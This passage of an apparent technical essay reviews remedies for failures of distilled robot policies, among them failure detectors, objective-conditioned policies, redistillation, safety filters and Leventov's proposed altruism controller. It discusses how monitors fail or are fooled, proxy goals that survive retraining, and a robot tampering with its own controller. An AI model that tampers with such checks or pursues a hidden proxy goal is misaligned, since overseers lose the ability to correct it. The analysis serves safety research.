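Results for robot policies are worse. In *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026), five detectors of unfamiliar inputs predicted a policy's failures with a balanced accuracy of 0.54 to 0.70, where guessing gets 0.5. The monitors in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026), which use a policy's internal activity, scored 0.86 to 1.00 in simulation but 0.70 and 0.60 on two tasks with a physical robot.

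A monitor can score well simply by tracking elapsed time, because failed attempts often last longer than successful ones. *EgoOddball* (2026) cites one whose AUROC dropped from 0.979 to 0.637 in a test that controlled for this. False alarms are another problem. *RAPT* (2026), on humanoid robots, attributes poor detection at low false-alarm rates to an overlap between the scores of familiar and unfamiliar cases. At 50 decisions a second, a false-alarm rate of 0.5% per decision would interrupt the robot every four seconds on average.

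Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar scenes would miss many learned values, because they can also affect behaviour in familiar scenes. The driving student that steered hard at its target points did so in clear weather on open roads. If the configurator stops penalising disturbance during an evacuation but the corridor looks exactly as it did in training, the policy will keep avoiding people with full confidence. Daw and colleagues' account of how brains choose between planning and habit has the same limitation.

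### Giving the policy the objective as an input

If the policy receives the weights on the cost terms along with the scene, it can respond when those weights change. It stays as fast as before because nothing checks its actions during use. Training takes more work because the planner has to supply examples under many weight settings. Six cost terms with five settings each already make 15,625 combinations.

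The settings have to include some that change the planner's choice. With a person in the left corridor, the planner goes right whenever the penalty for disturbing people is above 2. If the penalties in training run from 5 to 20, the planner always goes right in this scene, and the network can ignore the penalty without making a mistake. It may still go right when the penalty is 0. If the penalties ran from 0 to 20, a network that ignored them would make mistakes during training.

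Control engineers use a related method for changes in the machine itself. *Parameter-Adaptive Approximate MPC* (2024) explains that an ordinary distilled controller needs new data and retraining every time someone retunes it. Its controller also uses the rate at which the best action changes with each physical parameter, and adjusts its output in proportion to the parameter change. Running on a very limited microcontroller, it swung up the poles of two different real carts. *Safety Meets Speed* (2025) combines a similar adjustment with short-horizon planning.

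Both methods adapt to a changed physical model, but extending them to a changed objective would not be straightforward. At a penalty of 20, slightly lowering the penalty doesn't change the robot's choice, so the rate of change is zero. A proportional adjustment would therefore keep sending the robot right even at a penalty of 0, missing the switch at 2. A policy also can't respond to a cost term that its designers add later, because it has no input for that term.

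### Distilling the policy again

When the objective or the world model changes, engineers can always have the planner produce new examples and train a new policy on them. This works even for kinds of change that nobody foresaw, but it is slow. For Hose's networks, producing the examples took about 500 core-hours (hours of work for one processor core) for the reactor and 4,100 for the quadcopter. Training took another 4 hours for the reactor and 37 for the quadcopter. Until the new policy is ready, the agent has to plan every step or act on the old objective.

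World models may soon change too often for the policy to be distilled again after each change. *AdaJEPA* (Wang, Bounou and colleagues, including LeCun, 2026) describes a planner that updates its world model after every action, using the difference between what the model predicted and what happened. One small update per step nearly doubled the success rate at pushing blocks of unfamiliar shapes. The system returns to the original model after each episode. A policy distilled from the original model would have none of the corrections, and nobody could distil a new one between two pushes.

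Starting from the old weights saves time, but Brown and Young's maze agents kept some of their earlier attractions through a second round of training. Old plans in the training data could also preserve an old objective. Even a policy trained from scratch can pick up a new proxy goal if the new examples don't rule it out. DAgger and minimax-regret training can help by supplying more of the situations where a policy goes wrong, provided the planner gets those situations right.

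### Leventov's altruism controller

In response to Byrnes's criticism of LeCun's design, Roman Leventov proposed several additions to the design. The most concrete is an "Altruism Controller", a module that would track how much of each plan's appeal comes from pro-social terms in the cost function, such as people's happiness, and how much comes from instrumental terms, such as power and resources. The normal balance would depend on the situation. For example, a robot might reasonably move its arm in whatever way saves energy, but its plan for the whole day should mostly serve people. If most of the appeal of a day's plan suddenly came from gaining resources, or if the situation was entirely new, the module would trigger higher-level planning or have the configurator adjust the actor.

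Leventov also suggested extra critics, trained to judge whether a plan respects disciplines such as ethics, psychology and game theory. A commenter replied that they had no idea what code would correspond to this. Another suggestion was to give the AI direct access to data from people's brains so that it could tell more reliably when someone was unhappy.

He concedes that the controller offers no "ironclad guarantee". It could fail unexpectedly, or the robot could tamper with it, though he points out that a robot able to do that could also tamper with the immutable cost. The proposal includes no code or experiments.

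The controller would be especially hard to apply to Mode-1, because it examines why a plan scored well, and a Mode-1 action has no plan or score behind it. To use the controller there, the agent would need to predict and score the results of the policy's actions, which means redoing much of the planner's work. The controller would also fail to flag the plan in Byrnes's heroin example, because that plan would look overwhelmingly pro-social.

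### What each remedy can catch

| Remedy | Lost skill | Proxy goal | Changed objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring proposals | Yes, if at least one proposal is good | Yes, if at least one proposal is good | Yes, at once, if a proposal suits the new objective |
| Safe plan in reserve | Blocks unsafe plans and those worse than the reserve | Limits its influence | Yes for costs, but new limits can make the reserve unsafe |
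| Testing before use | Yes, in the states covered | Yes, in the states covered | No |
| Returning to the planner | Yes, if the detector notices | Only if the scene also looks unfamiliar | No |
| Objective as an input | No | Only where changing the weights exposes it | Yes, within the trained range |
| Distilling again | Yes, if the new examples cover the failure | Only if the new examples rule it out | Yes, after a delay |
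| Altruism controller (untested) | Only by noticing new situations | If the plan owes unusually much to instrumental terms | No |

An engineer could combine several of the methods in the table. For example, a policy could take the cost weights as an input and offer varied proposals, with a shield and a reserve plan as backups. The combination would still have some of the same weaknesses as the individual methods.

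A check made with a faulty world model has the same fault. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, warn that safety filters built on world models can confidently classify a risky, unfamiliar situation as safe. Their filter treats high uncertainty in the model as a hazard in itself. *When World Models Lie* (2026) proposes a filter that compares each prediction with what the robot then observes, and becomes more cautious as the errors grow. This helps more with later errors than with the first, because the filter can respond only after an observation differs from a prediction.

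Suppose a policy proposes a collision in 2% of decisions, and the check misses 14% of collisions. If the two kinds of mistake are unrelated, 0.28% of decisions end in a collision. But if all the bad proposals involve people sitting on the floor, whom the perception network fails to recognise, the check misses all of these collisions, the full 2% get through, and considering more proposals won't help.

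More trustworthy checks also tend to take more resources. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveyed roughly 150 ways of judging robot behaviour and found that the fewer resources a verdict takes, and the earlier and more often it is given, the less you can infer from a high score about how well the task went. A policy's own uncertainty takes almost no resources to measure, but it mainly reflects the policy rather than its success at the task. A person watching the robot is a much better judge, but far too slow and expensive to consult 50 times a second. The reserve-plan method partly avoids this trade-off because the engineers had an accurate model of a quadcopter, but nobody has such a model of a family kitchen.

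All these remedies except the altruism controller treat the objective as correct, so the better they work, the more faithfully the agent carries out any mistake in it. If an engineer accidentally set the penalty for disturbing people to zero, the perfect copy of the corridor planner, acting alone, would go on avoiding people. But if the world model scored the copy's proposals against the new cost, the robot would start pushing past people on its next trip.
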